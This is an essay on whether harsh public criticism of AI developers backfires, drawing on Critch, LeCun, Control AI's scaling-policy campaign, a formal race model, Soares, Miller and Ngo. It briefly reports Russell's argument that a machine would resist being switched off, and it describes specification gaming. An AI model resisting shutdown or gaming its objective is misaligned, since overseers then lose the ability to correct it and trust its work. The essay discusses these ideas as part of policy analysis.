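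Critch shares most of the critics' fears. His LessWrong profile lists a research fellowship at Yudkowsky's institute and part-time work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He signed the 2023 pause letter early and argued for it, and he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%. He is also willing to name companies. In the same post, he calls Microsoft's deployment of AI models reckless and says the company should probably lose the right to train large ones.

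### LeCun's views before and after

Critch used to find LeCun thoughtful, and often agreed with him that safe AI would need well-written laws as well as machines with the right goals. As Critch remembers it, many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, both online and in private, between roughly 2015 and 2020. By 2023 LeCun's public opinions on AI risk seemed much worse to Critch, who blamed many of LeCun's opponents for lowering the quality of the discussion around LeCun. Critch regretted not objecting at the time. He also worried that the public would treat other leaders, such as Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the same way, with the same result.

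The post quotes none of the rude messages and none of LeCun's statements. But he has argued about AI in public for more than a decade, so readers can compare his earlier and later statements.

LeCun took charge of AI research at Facebook, now Meta, at the end of 2013. In May 2014 a Reddit user asked him about Yudkowsky's work. He answered that machines able to threaten humanity were still very far off, but that people should take the problem very seriously, as they had with nuclear technology and biotechnology. He sounded more dismissive by January 2015, when he told *Popular Science* that most people who worried about a superintelligent machine removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers or even computer scientists.

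In the autumn of 2019 LeCun debated Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, on Facebook. Russell argued that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people switching it off. LeCun thought this could matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build such machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them foolish goals without safeguards. He suggested several remedies, including adding new rules to a machine's objective whenever it misbehaved in an unforeseen way, much as laws do for people, and building a second machine to stop the first. This was late in the period Critch describes. LeCun still held the view about laws that Critch had admired, and he already had the scornful tone that Critch would complain about in 2023.

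In the spring of 2023 LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI scientist, argued together against the proposed pause. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* describes both men as highly sceptical of "AI doomerism" in general. Around the same time, LeCun told Yudkowsky on Twitter that a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, was "utterly impossible". A participant in the discussion of *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* thought this too strong, but also found Yudkowsky's version of the scenario crazy. They thought LeCun really meant that people could probably manage the problem in various ways, so developers should carry on and reconsider if things started to look bleak.

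That is close to what he had said in 2019. His central claim, that ordinary engineering will deal with the danger as it appears, hardly changed during the years of alleged rudeness. He does seem more certain in 2023 than in 2014, which is consistent with hardening. But much of the change in tone had come by January 2015, when, by Critch's dating, the rudeness had barely begun. "Utterly impossible" also comes from a Twitter argument, where people rarely qualify what they say.

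LeCun's own explanation is about who controls AI. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from March 2024, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", and complained about people who want to keep AI locked up for security reasons. Someone who believes this has a good reason to oppose AI-risk researchers however politely they write, because many of their proposals would leave powerful AI in fewer hands. The belief was also convenient for LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, because Meta was then giving its models away and its main competitors were not.

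His technical opinions support the same conclusion. He told Ng's audience why he doubted that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would ever scale up to general human-level intelligence. A scientist with that view will see little sense in pausing their development, and ChatGPT's success gave him less reason to worry than it gave many others.

Temperament also matters. In the 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, the host introduced LeCun as an outspoken man who liked to explore provocative ideas on Twitter and Facebook. He was unlikely to become gentler when AI risk became front-page news.

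One of LeCun's other quarrels is evidence against the idea that rudeness hardens his opinions. Gary Marcus's *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* describes years of public fighting with LeCun over the limits of this kind of AI. The fighting got worse in November 2022, when Meta released a language model called Galactica and withdrew it after three days. The two men traded insults, someone briefly considered a libel suit, and neither wanted to speak to the other. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, by Marcus's account, LeCun was saying almost exactly what Marcus had been saying about language models. Marcus is not a neutral source, and LeCun may have found it easier to see the flaws in language models once a competitor had the famous one, but the insults did not stop him from moving towards Marcus's view.

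Critch writes in his post that he began to worry about extinction in 2010, when Ng came to Berkeley and convinced him that people would build human-level AI within their lifetimes. Yet Ng later made his remark about overpopulation on Mars, and by 2023 he was opposing the pause alongside LeCun. Critch does not suggest that anyone had been rude to Ng. He doesn't compare Ng with LeCun, but if Ng became dismissive without being abused, LeCun might have done so too. However, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, became much more worried in 2023, so being an eminent AI scientist didn't make LeCun's path inevitable.

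Cause and effect may also run the other way. Safety advocates may have been rude to LeCun because he had told reporters that people like them did not know what they were talking about. In that case, their rudeness and his later dismissiveness both follow from a disagreement that already existed in 2015.

The public record cannot separate these explanations. LeCun's technical views, his fear of concentrated power, his job and his temperament would together account for what he said in 2023 even if everyone had been polite to him. Rudeness could also have contributed, but Critch says that some of it happened in private, so LeCun is one of the few people who could show that it did. A weaker version of Critch's complaint, that LeCun argues worse with people who annoy him, has better support. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, by a LessWrong member who did not agree with everything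 LeCun said, describes him as "articulate / thoughtful" in the 2024 interview, where Fridman gave him plenty of time and a friendly hearing. But anyone can explain himself better in an interview than in a tweet, so even this version is hard to test.

### Why companies might disclose less

Critch begins his argument about OpenAI by judging that the company had on balance made extinction less likely, a view many of his readers rejected. He thought it had done so mainly by releasing products useful enough to spread and fallible enough to worry people, which gave the public something concrete to talk about. He liked its testimony to Congress and its charter, which he thought put it under great pressure from its staff and the public to behave well. He also thought it had largely done what it said it would.

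Critch thought OpenAI received more criticism than less forthcoming laboratories because its products and public statements were easy to find and attack. He called this "shooting the messenger". He argued that other companies, including future ones, would learn from it to be less forthright. People outside the companies would then know less about the danger and be less able to organise against it.

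If this argument is right, companies will conceal information even if they have no particular feelings about their critics. Companies that nobody has criticised will do so too, so comparing OpenAI with its competitors could make the attacks look harmless even if they did harm.

Whether criticism discourages disclosure depends on how critics treat companies that keep quiet. Suppose a developer gains 5 units of goodwill from customers, recruits and legislators by publishing a mediocre safety policy, then loses 8 when critics attack the policy, for a net loss of 3. If critics ignore developers with no policy, the company does better to publish nothing. If it would lose 4 units through criticism for having no policy, it does better to publish. So critics could attack weak policies as harshly as they liked without discouraging companies from publishing them, provided they were hard enough on companies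 with no policy. In practice critics find that difficult, because those companies haven't said anything they can quote.

Comparing OpenAI to a messenger is unfair to its critics in one respect. A messenger doesn't cause the bad news he brings, but OpenAI was building the technology it warned about, and Microsoft could deploy OpenAI's models only because OpenAI had partnered with it. Many critics were objecting to what OpenAI did. Critch's argument applies most directly when critics hold a company's own admission against it.

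### The campaign against scaling policies

A few months later a campaign did use such admissions. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a commitment to test increasingly powerful models for dangerous abilities and to have matching safeguards in place before going further. Other developers were promoting the same idea ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. A new group, Control AI, set out to stop the summit from endorsing such policies. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argues that the policies only looked cautious and would let companies keep building more powerful models without limits.

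Its advertisements quoted people in the field on the danger of their own work. A truck drove around Parliament Square in London displaying these quotes, including Sam Altman's remark that the bad outcome for advanced AI was "lights out for all of us".

Tyler Johnston, an animal-welfare campaigner who later founded an AI watchdog called The Midas Project, objected to these advertisements on the Effective Altruism Forum. He supported pressure campaigns and was trying to work out how to run them. He compared the way they usually fail to specification gaming, in which an AI system follows its instructions literally but misses their purpose. A campaign meant to improve companies' behaviour can easily reward them for appearing to improve, and they respond with cosmetic compliance.

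In his view, it was good for AI leaders to speak openly about extinction, because it encouraged legislators and the public to take the subject seriously. He thought safety policies deserved praise too, even inadequate ones. If campaigners used such statements and policies against the companies, chief executives would talk less about the dangers of their products, and companies would be slower to release policies that brought them more trouble than having none. Legislators might also scrutinise the developers who admitted the risk instead of those who kept quiet about it.

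Johnston described the relationship as a kind of repeated game, in which campaigners who want a company to behave more safely in the coming years should cooperate whenever it takes a step in that direction and punish it only when it doesn't. His example was Mercy for Animals, an animal-welfare group that publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for promising to treat its chickens better. Johnston doubted that anyone there thought Popeyes had stopped abusing animals. They praised it to show Popeyes and its competitors that a company would get some credit for moving ahead of the others.

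Someone who mostly agreed with Johnston explained that the campaigners probably thought people were entitled to ask why the head of a laboratory was doing work that he believed had a real chance of killing everyone. In Control AI's view, the developers had also already defected, since they were building ever larger models that they knew to be unsafe.

The repeated game can't settle this, because it specifies how to respond to cooperation or defection but not how to decide which one a move is. A company that publishes a weak safety policy while training a more powerful model has cooperated if judged by the policy and defected if judged by the model. Johnston and Control AI could both follow his rule and still treat Anthropic in opposite ways.

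They also disagreed about whether the policies were worth having. Johnston thought they were a first step that campaigners ought to protect, while Control AI thought they let companies avoid real limits, and so would have counted it a success if a developer were discouraged from having one. Control AI did, however, need developers to be candid about extinction, because its case against them rested heavily on their own estimates of the danger. Without those estimates, it would have had much less to display on a truck.

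Another participant disagreed with Johnston, writing that the risk of heads of AI laboratories going silent was "close to zero" because they enjoyed controlling the public debate and others would take it over if they withdrew. The participant argued that belligerent activists had helped moderate ones in the animal and climate movements, so one organisation could accuse AI leaders of hypocrisy while another praised them for speaking out. Johnston accepted that extreme activism can make modest reforms look reasonable (the "radical flank effect"), but doubted that this works when the activists attack the modest reform itself. He had campaigned for cage-free eggs, and said that activists who called cage-free farming a scam only strengthened the myth that it made no difference, although the evidence was that it nearly halved the hours hens spent suffering.

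The other participant retracted the objection, though Johnston had answered only part of it. His experience with eggs suggests that attacks on a reform can put the public off it, but it isn't evidence about whether executives stop talking.

Developers went on publishing policies, despite the fear that they would publish fewer. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments had begun asking companies for such documents, and this pressure may have outweighed any discouragement from campaigners. Anthropic kept its policy for more than two years before weakening its central pledge in February 2026. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* gives competition as the reason.

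Control AI counts the campaign as a success. It says that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies and that the prime minister avoided the term even when asked about it directly. The group is assessing its own work, and the communiqué might have left the policies out without the campaign. But the claimed success lies in what the British government did, and a developer's resentment would not diminish that.

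### Promoting enmity

On 9 March 2026 Critch returned to the subject in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), with a broader worry about people who describe others as enemies. The danger, in his summary, is that promoting enmity leads to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe.

He distinguishes enmity from conflict. People in conflict may be working hard on a solution that suits both sides, whereas enemies generally don't look for one. People who start out convinced that they must destroy each other to get what they want are more likely to try, and telling them they are enemies strengthens that conviction, even if the speaker hates nobody and says nothing false. Even a person who is sure that two leaders hate each other can choose how often to mention it, and to whom.

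In his examples, a woman called Alice comments on the leaders of two groups, X and Y, that have a tense and dangerous relationship.

| Degree of promotion | What Alice does |
|---|---|
| None | Someone from a third group asks her privately whether the leaders hate each other, and she says she isn't sure or would rather leave the question to them |
| Minimal | She once tells a colleague with no connection to X or Y that the leaders basically hate each other |
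| Weak | She says the same to a few colleagues who do have connections to X and Y |
| Moderate | She tells a meeting that involves both groups that they obviously want to destroy each other if they can |
| Strong | She tells X's leader, in a prominent social media post, that Y's leader hates him and wants to destroy him |

Alice's audience grows down the list, but her claims also get stronger, from "basically hate each other" to "wants to destroy you". A reader who finds the last post the worst might object only because they think Alice is exaggerating, and wouldn't mind her telling a large audience the truth.

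Critch thought that perhaps hundreds of people were doing this to some degree, and that activists were especially prone to it because stories about enemies attract attention. His public example was a tweet in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch didn't think they would, and he was struck that none of the most prominent replies questioned whether it helped to set military leaders against AI developers.

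He believes that such talk raises the risk of extinction, but he tries to show only that it can do harm in one way, and he admits that the benefits of open discussion might outweigh that harm. The post gives no example of someone's words turning two AI leaders into enemies.

Several replies argued that enmity is often one-sided already. If A treats B as an enemy and B hasn't noticed, B may be better off being told. One commenter thought that people who promote enmity usually believe they are warning a side that is too trusting. Another went further and said that the damage is partly intended, because once B hits back, A can no longer attack without consequences and has a reason to negotiate. Critch agreed that warnings can help their recipients but denied that Yudkowsky was giving one, since Yudkowsky had been attacking both Hegseth and Amodei in other posts and was therefore feeding hostility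 on both sides. The first commenter reread the tweet and took it as a warning to political leaders in general that AI companies were a threat to them.

The same commenter still accepted that mutual enmity has drawbacks. It becomes harder to show A that it is making a mistake, B wastes effort on hurting A for its own sake, and A may win. Another reader worried that the tweet to Hegseth might encourage governments to restrict developers' safety measures in the name of sovereignty. The tweet would then backfire through third parties, even if it hardened no developer.

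People also disagree about who started the hostility between AI-risk researchers and the industry. Mike Levine argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that safety advocates did not create it. In his view, people who blame them have to assume that industry without oversight is the natural state of affairs, so that any attempt to regulate it looks like the first hostile act. If he is right, restraint by the researchers would not remove the main cause of the hostility.

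Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, regrets that there was not more enmity earlier. He points out that the LessWrong community gave DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic considerable support despite having bad feelings about them, and thinks clear enmity would have forced people to decide where they stood. But people can stop helping these companies, as he wanted, without hating them. Someone can decline to work for a laboratory, and advise friends to do the same, without wanting to destroy it.

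The most direct challenge to Critch concerns honesty. One reader used the bad relationship between Altman and Amodei as an example. Policymakers go to summits assuming that the heads of AI companies can work together about as well as other executives do, and governance researchers write plans that depend on this. If the assumption is false, people who politely avoid the subject leave others to make bad plans. This reader also thought that adjusting what you say for any purpose other than finding the truth tends to go wrong and lose your audience's trust.

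Critch's distinction between lying and choosing what to emphasise answers this only in part. Alice can avoid gossiping about two leaders without doing much harm. But someone drafting an agreement that relies on the leaders' cooperation needs to know that they detest each other, and Alice would be lying if she said "I'm not sure" when she was sure. The advice works better for avoiding gratuitous hostility than for deciding whether to disclose awkward facts.

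Another argument was over whether people who build superintelligent AI are simply enemies. One commenter said that anyone who insists on building something likely to destroy humanity has to be stopped, and that no compromise with them is possible. Someone else replied that critics should condemn what people do without telling them what kind of person they are. An engineer who hears that his job makes him a murderer may start to see himself as a bad person and feel free to do other bad things, and his friends may conclude that talking to him is useless. The same person also thought that people resist being told how to feel about evidence they haven't judged for themselves, which resembles reactance.

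The first commenter wasn't trying to persuade AI researchers, reasoning that however many resigned, others would take their jobs for the money, so persuading individuals would gain very little time. Whether it makes sense to be gentle with developers' staff depends on how replaceable they are. If a few hundred people have skills that a company can't easily hire elsewhere, it matters a great deal whether a critic hardens them. If staff are easy to replace, a critic might reasonably care more about voters.

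### A model of a race between enemies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why enmity between developers could be dangerous. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster.

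In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, provided the AI is safe. At e = 1, it considers another team's success no better than a disaster. The model excludes values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to another team's success.

Suppose a team's rival has a 0.9 chance of building AI safely. If the rival wins, the team's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 − e), where e is its enmity towards the rival. If the team wins, its expected payoff is s, its own chance of building AI safely. It therefore gains by winning whenever s is above 0.9(1 − e). At e = 0.2 that threshold is 0.72, so the team would rather win with a chance of disaster just under 28% than let the rival win with a 10% chance. At e = 0.8 the threshold drops to 0.18, and the team would accept nearly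 an 82% chance of disaster to win. It would still prefer to win more safely if it could.

The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In the simplest case none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

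s = μ/(en)

unless this comes to more than 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety. More enmity or more teams make s smaller. A larger μ makes it bigger, because differences in skill then decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Setting μ to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

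| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Reducing enmity makes the race safer in every row of the table. The researchers suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

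This model is awkward for Critch's argument about candour because ignorant teams are always the safest in it, while a team that knows it is close behind a competitor has a reason to cut corners. OpenAI's public releases, which Critch praised for waking up the public, also showed its competitors what it could do. A developer could be open about dangers and safeguards while keeping quiet about its progress, but a convincing warning often reveals both. However, the paper also notes that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach agreements, so it doesn't simply recommend secrecy.

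The model makes strong assumptions. It treats every precaution as a handicap, but a reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that systems may need some safety to work in the real world at all. It also leaves out government, although one reader proposed adding a regulator. The enmity term, e, covers any reason for wanting to beat a rival, including money, so two companies with friendly leaders could still have a high e.

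The model also doesn't show that public criticism raises e. It contains no critics, and the modellers set the level of enmity before the race starts. When an AI-risk researcher attacks OpenAI, the company may come to dislike the researcher, but that doesn't mean it cares more about beating Google. The model is more relevant to Critch's 2026 post, because telling one AI leader that another wants to destroy him could plausibly raise e between them.

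Criticism could even lower e, which measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds disaster. Suppose a developer values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, so e is 0.5. If a critic convinces the developer that disaster is as bad as −1, the gap between winning and losing stays at 0.5 while the gap between winning and disaster grows to 2, so e falls to 0.25. If all five teams in the ignorant case came to believe this, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. A harsh critic might both frighten a developer in this way and make it hate a competitor, and the model does not determine which effect would be larger.

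## The case for speaking out even if the developer digs in

The main reply to the worry about backfiring is that critics are often addressing third parties rather than the developer. If they persuade third parties who can restrain the developer, the developer's reaction matters less.

### How third parties can restrain a developer

Developers need skilled staff, and criticism can put off recruits or prompt resignations whatever the chief executive thinks of the critic. One LessWrong reader guessed that many bright people in the community would be building more capable AI by now if they didn't think it likely to cause human extinction, but nobody has counted them. Resignations can backfire if only the doubters leave.

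Legislators have more power, since a law can bind both a hardened developer and its competitors. So far, AI safety advocates have made most of their policy gains quietly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits their "inside game" with results such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act. It also calls these successes fragile, because President Trump rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Public support might have made them harder to undo. But the industry can appeal to voters as well. In August 2025, backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a network of political groups with more than $100 million to help candidates who favoured AI and oppose those who didn't.

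Customers and investors could withhold money. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who wants the public to shun AI developers, doubts that a boycott of Google or Microsoft would work, since hundreds of millions of people would have to give up Gmail or Windows. He is more hopeful about investors, many of whom already avoid tobacco and gambling. But if ethical investors sell their shares, less scrupulous ones can buy them.

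Criticism of one developer teaches its competitors what conduct will draw criticism. In 2025 the protest group PauseAI demonstrated against Google DeepMind, accusing it of breaking safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Even if DeepMind ignored the demonstrators, another developer might have noticed that breaking a promise can lead to protests. That developer might also have decided to promise less, as Critch's argument about disclosure would predict.

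### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a public criticism has a 20% chance of producing a change worth 10 units to the critic, and a 30% chance of hardening the developer at a cost of 6. Otherwise nothing happens. These numbers, like all the others in this example, are invented. The expected value of speaking is

0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 2 − 1.8 = +0.2

so the critic should speak, but only just. Small changes to the estimates reverse the answer.

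| Chance of hardening | Effect on third parties | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 2 − 1.8 | +0.2 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 − 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 40% | +1 | 2 − 2.4 + 1 | +0.6 |
| 40% | −1 | 2 − 2.4 − 1 | −1.4 |

If criticism doesn't benefit third parties, the critic breaks even when the chance of hardening the developer is one in three. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to tell 30% from 40%, and experiments in which students were insulted don't help much. A third-party benefit of 1 raises the break-even point to 50%, which leaves more room for error in the estimate.

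The third-party estimate can easily decide whether a critic should speak out, but critics have little evidence for it. Suppose the critic hopes for a law worth 300. If the criticism makes it one percentage point more likely, that is worth 3, more than the entire expected harm from hardening. If the criticism makes it only a tenth of a point more likely, that is worth 0.3, and at a 40% chance of hardening the critic should keep quiet. No study could detect the difference between these two effects, so people rely on their general views about politics. Someone who thinks voters are nearly ready to demand a strict law will speak out, while someone who expects legislators to take developers' advice will worry more about upsetting the developers.

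Critics also disagree about whether developers can change their minds. Miller says a decade of friendly persuasion has failed, including sending sympathetic people to work inside the companies. If he is right, the 20% should be close to zero, and almost all the benefit of speaking out has to come from third parties.

Critics can choose milder words instead of harsh criticism or silence. If milder words reduced the chance of hardening from 40% to 20%, and the third-party benefit only from 1 to 0.8, the result would be 2 − 1.2 + 0.8 = +1.6, compared with +0.6 for the harsh version. So even if speaking is better than silence, it doesn't follow that critics should be harsh.

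### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, bases his argument for bluntness on how outsiders respond to it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to say what they believe about AI, "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. By courage he means naming the real problem, which can be done politely. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but talks to a senator only about terrorists making bioweapons, lacks courage in this sense.

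At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to say what they feared. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he or she was much more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares was also surprised by the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised it privately. A LessWrong reader who recommended the post found its argument only moderately convincing, because it relied so much on endorsements that might not be representative. At best, the endorsements are evidence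 that blunt warnings can win over third parties, and they provide very little evidence about how developers react.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped to write it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, and thought the mild version had misled people. Senator Ted Cruz later called AI regulation a handicap in the race with China, and J. D. Vance called it a gift to established technology companies. Soares thinks they took the bill for ordinary business regulation because people who expect human extinction would usually ask for more than annual reports.

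Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, asked in the comments who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors that lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. He attributed Washington's growing interest almost entirely to improvements in AI. He also found it annoying when people treated contentious claims as obvious. Soares recalled that he, too, had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass, but thought it would have helped the public debate more. They disagreed partly about how much that debate mattered.

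The right answer may also depend on the year. Another commenter met strong resistance to the word "extinction" while working on a report in 2023, but found whole government offices receptive by 2025. Soares's friend also said that courage working in 2025 didn't prove it would have worked in 2023.

It is also unclear whether extinction is the best subject to be blunt about. A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI wrote that recruiting people through other worries had failed. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI had shared PauseAI's material, and nobody had taken it up. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests instead that fears about jobs and surveillance may get legislators to consider the risk of extinction.

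### Miller's argument for stigma

Miller wants critics to condemn the people as well as the danger. In a comment on Soares's post, he called for the public to denounce developers' employees as traitors. He argues that people attach moral judgements to persons, and that a parent who sees someone threatening their children denounces that person. In his view, AI-risk researchers who won't call developers evil therefore look as if they don't believe their own warnings.

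He had explained in 2023 how stigma might slow AI down. Engineers would leave a field that made them unwelcome as friends, partners and tenants. Investors would stay away, followed by suppliers, lawyers and banks. Legislators could then pass bans that ordinary people would help to enforce by reporting offenders. His precedents are human cloning in the 1990s and chemical weapons, which governments could ban after the First World War because the public already found them horrifying.

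One reader replied that stigma would have to be nearly universal, as strong as the one against incest or child abuse, to hold back such a profitable technology. Pornography carries a weaker stigma and is a huge industry. Miller answered that a few people can make pornography with a few thousand dollars of equipment, whereas advanced AI needs large investments, computing facilities and skilled teams, so disapproval could obstruct it at more points. This is a fair reply about private companies, but it is less convincing about a government that wants the technology for national security and can fund it through taxes.

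Partial stigma could harden a developer by changing who works there. The same reader feared that it would leave decisions about AI to people who were happy "working in the dark". Miller's own account of other stigmatised fields supports this fear. He wrote that researchers in areas such as intelligence and sex differences had become self-selected for orneriness and had learned to cope with attacks. He expected AI researchers to give way because they had no such practice. But if only some of them left, those who stayed would be the ones who cared least what critics thought.

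The participant who had answered Miller with the example of vegetarians also warned that a small minority who call the majority evil can damage their own cause. Onlookers then have to decide which side is bad, and both sides lose moral standing in this "moral-duel", when a new movement has little to spare. Miller replied that critics of AI were not a minority. In a survey quoted in the discussion, 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. He thought those who agreed mainly needed to discover how many others shared their view.

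Another participant said that people who call meat-eating murder accuse nearly everybody, while people who condemn a race to superintelligence accuse only those who build and fund it. This weakens the comparison with vegetarians. Still, many people who would agree with a survey question would not shun a neighbour for working at OpenAI. The participant who gave the warning also noted that the public looks to AI scientists and company heads to judge whether the danger is real, so a campaign against them could discredit the people whose warnings would help it most.

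Stigma can also backfire politically. After Miller took his case to a conservative conference, a reader objected that he had presented AI as a liberal project and that this might encourage liberals to support it.

### Candour as a reason of its own

Some critics defend speaking out as a matter of honesty as well as effectiveness. Connor Leahy, who heads Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe complained in 2023 that many people in AI safety privately thought progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly praised the scaling policies. These people thought a halt was unrealistic and feared losing influence if they asked for one. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because it predictably leaves the public with a false belief. It also hurt those who did speak out, since people told Leahy and Gabe when they called for a halt that they were a minority even within AI safety.

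One commenter objected that hiding an opinion may be misleading but isn't what most people call a lie. Someone who prefers a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, provided they don't hide their preference. Another commenter suspected that many of the people accused of dishonesty didn't agree that everything should stop.

Despite these objections, researchers still have a narrower duty not to mislead the public about the danger. A researcher might put the chance that a developer's next model will cause a catastrophe at 10%, but tell a journalist only that the company takes safety seriously, to avoid upsetting its chief executive. Even if the remark were true, it would mislead the journalist's readers about the danger. The researcher would have put the developer's feelings ahead of the interests of people who never agreed to run the risk.

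For someone who accepts this duty, a result of −0.4 in the earlier calculation is not enough to justify misleading the public. Leahy and Gabe admit that honesty reduces people's influence in the short term, and think people should accept this loss. But a duty not to mislead doesn't require researchers to announce every opinion or choose the most hurtful words.

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then replied, still vaguely, that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Marcus's challenge may have embarrassed Altman, but it got a franker answer in front of legislators,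 which a private conversation afterwards could not have done.

### What confrontation might do to the critics' own side

Richard Ngo wrote during the debate over a pause that he worried about the effect of confrontation on AI-risk researchers themselves. He worked at OpenAI at the time, and disclosed the conflict of interest after a reader suggested he do so. He has since resigned, according to the podcast Manifold.

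Ngo sketched two futures, and admitted that he was exaggerating both. In the better one, people in AI safety know more about the most advanced systems than anyone else, and the best young engineers seek them out. When the public demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to make it work. In the worse one, AI safety resembles the environmental movement, reaching more people but alienating many of the experts it needs. Activists exaggerate the dangers of existing systems and oppose useful safety research in case it helps developers, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The laws they win are messy and full of gaps. Ngo thought there were already signs of this, such as somebody in an AI safety setting calling a friend of his "worse than Hitler".

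Ngo did not oppose public advocacy for strong rules, but asked advocates to reduce the harm it does to the community's culture. One reader replied that it was just as easy to imagine the opposite of the two outcomes Ngo described. The technical community might discover too little while drawing more talent into building powerful systems, and a broad movement might win laws and money, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Ngo agreed about the money for clean energy, but thought it would be harder to speed up AI safety research that way because its progress is harder to measure.

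If Ngo is right, criticism can backfire even when every developer ignores it. It could also make it harder to influence developers through legislation, because legislators need engineers willing to help them write rules. People who work in AI safety have disagreed about which mistakes the movement has made. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked them, common answers included putting people off with weird or extreme views and encouraging a race by supporting the leading companies, though the movement could have made both mistakes. The physicist Max Tegmark later divided AI safety into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called that framing counterproductive.

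### Conduct, policy and character

Critics can condemn an act, such as releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. They can condemn a policy, such as training stronger models without knowing how to control them. Or they can condemn a person's character, for example by calling a chief executive evil. A company can finish its tests next time or abandon a policy, but it's much less clear what someone accused of being evil could do to satisfy the critic.

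Some of the harshest critics of developers' conduct in the discussion of Soares's post still would not condemn the developers' characters. One believed that most employees of the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history and were morally responsible for it, but argued that they might behave well in other circumstances and that an apology doesn't undo the harm of wrongly calling someone evil. Another warned that calling people evil closes off communication and gradual change. Miller agreed that the word polarises people, and thought the time had come to do so.

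Two of the people he wanted to stigmatise replied. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, objected after the discussion turned to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Much of his extended family had died in the Holocaust, and he wrote that such comparisons did not make him want to engage with the people making them. That is a loss of contact, but it doesn't necessarily mean he became more committed to OpenAI's plans. An Anthropic employee, who saw around a 25% chance that their own work was a horrible mistake, thought it fair to condemn companies for breaking commitments and people for cowardly statements. But the employee thought that "evil" would seem disingenuous to anyone who had met the people concerned.

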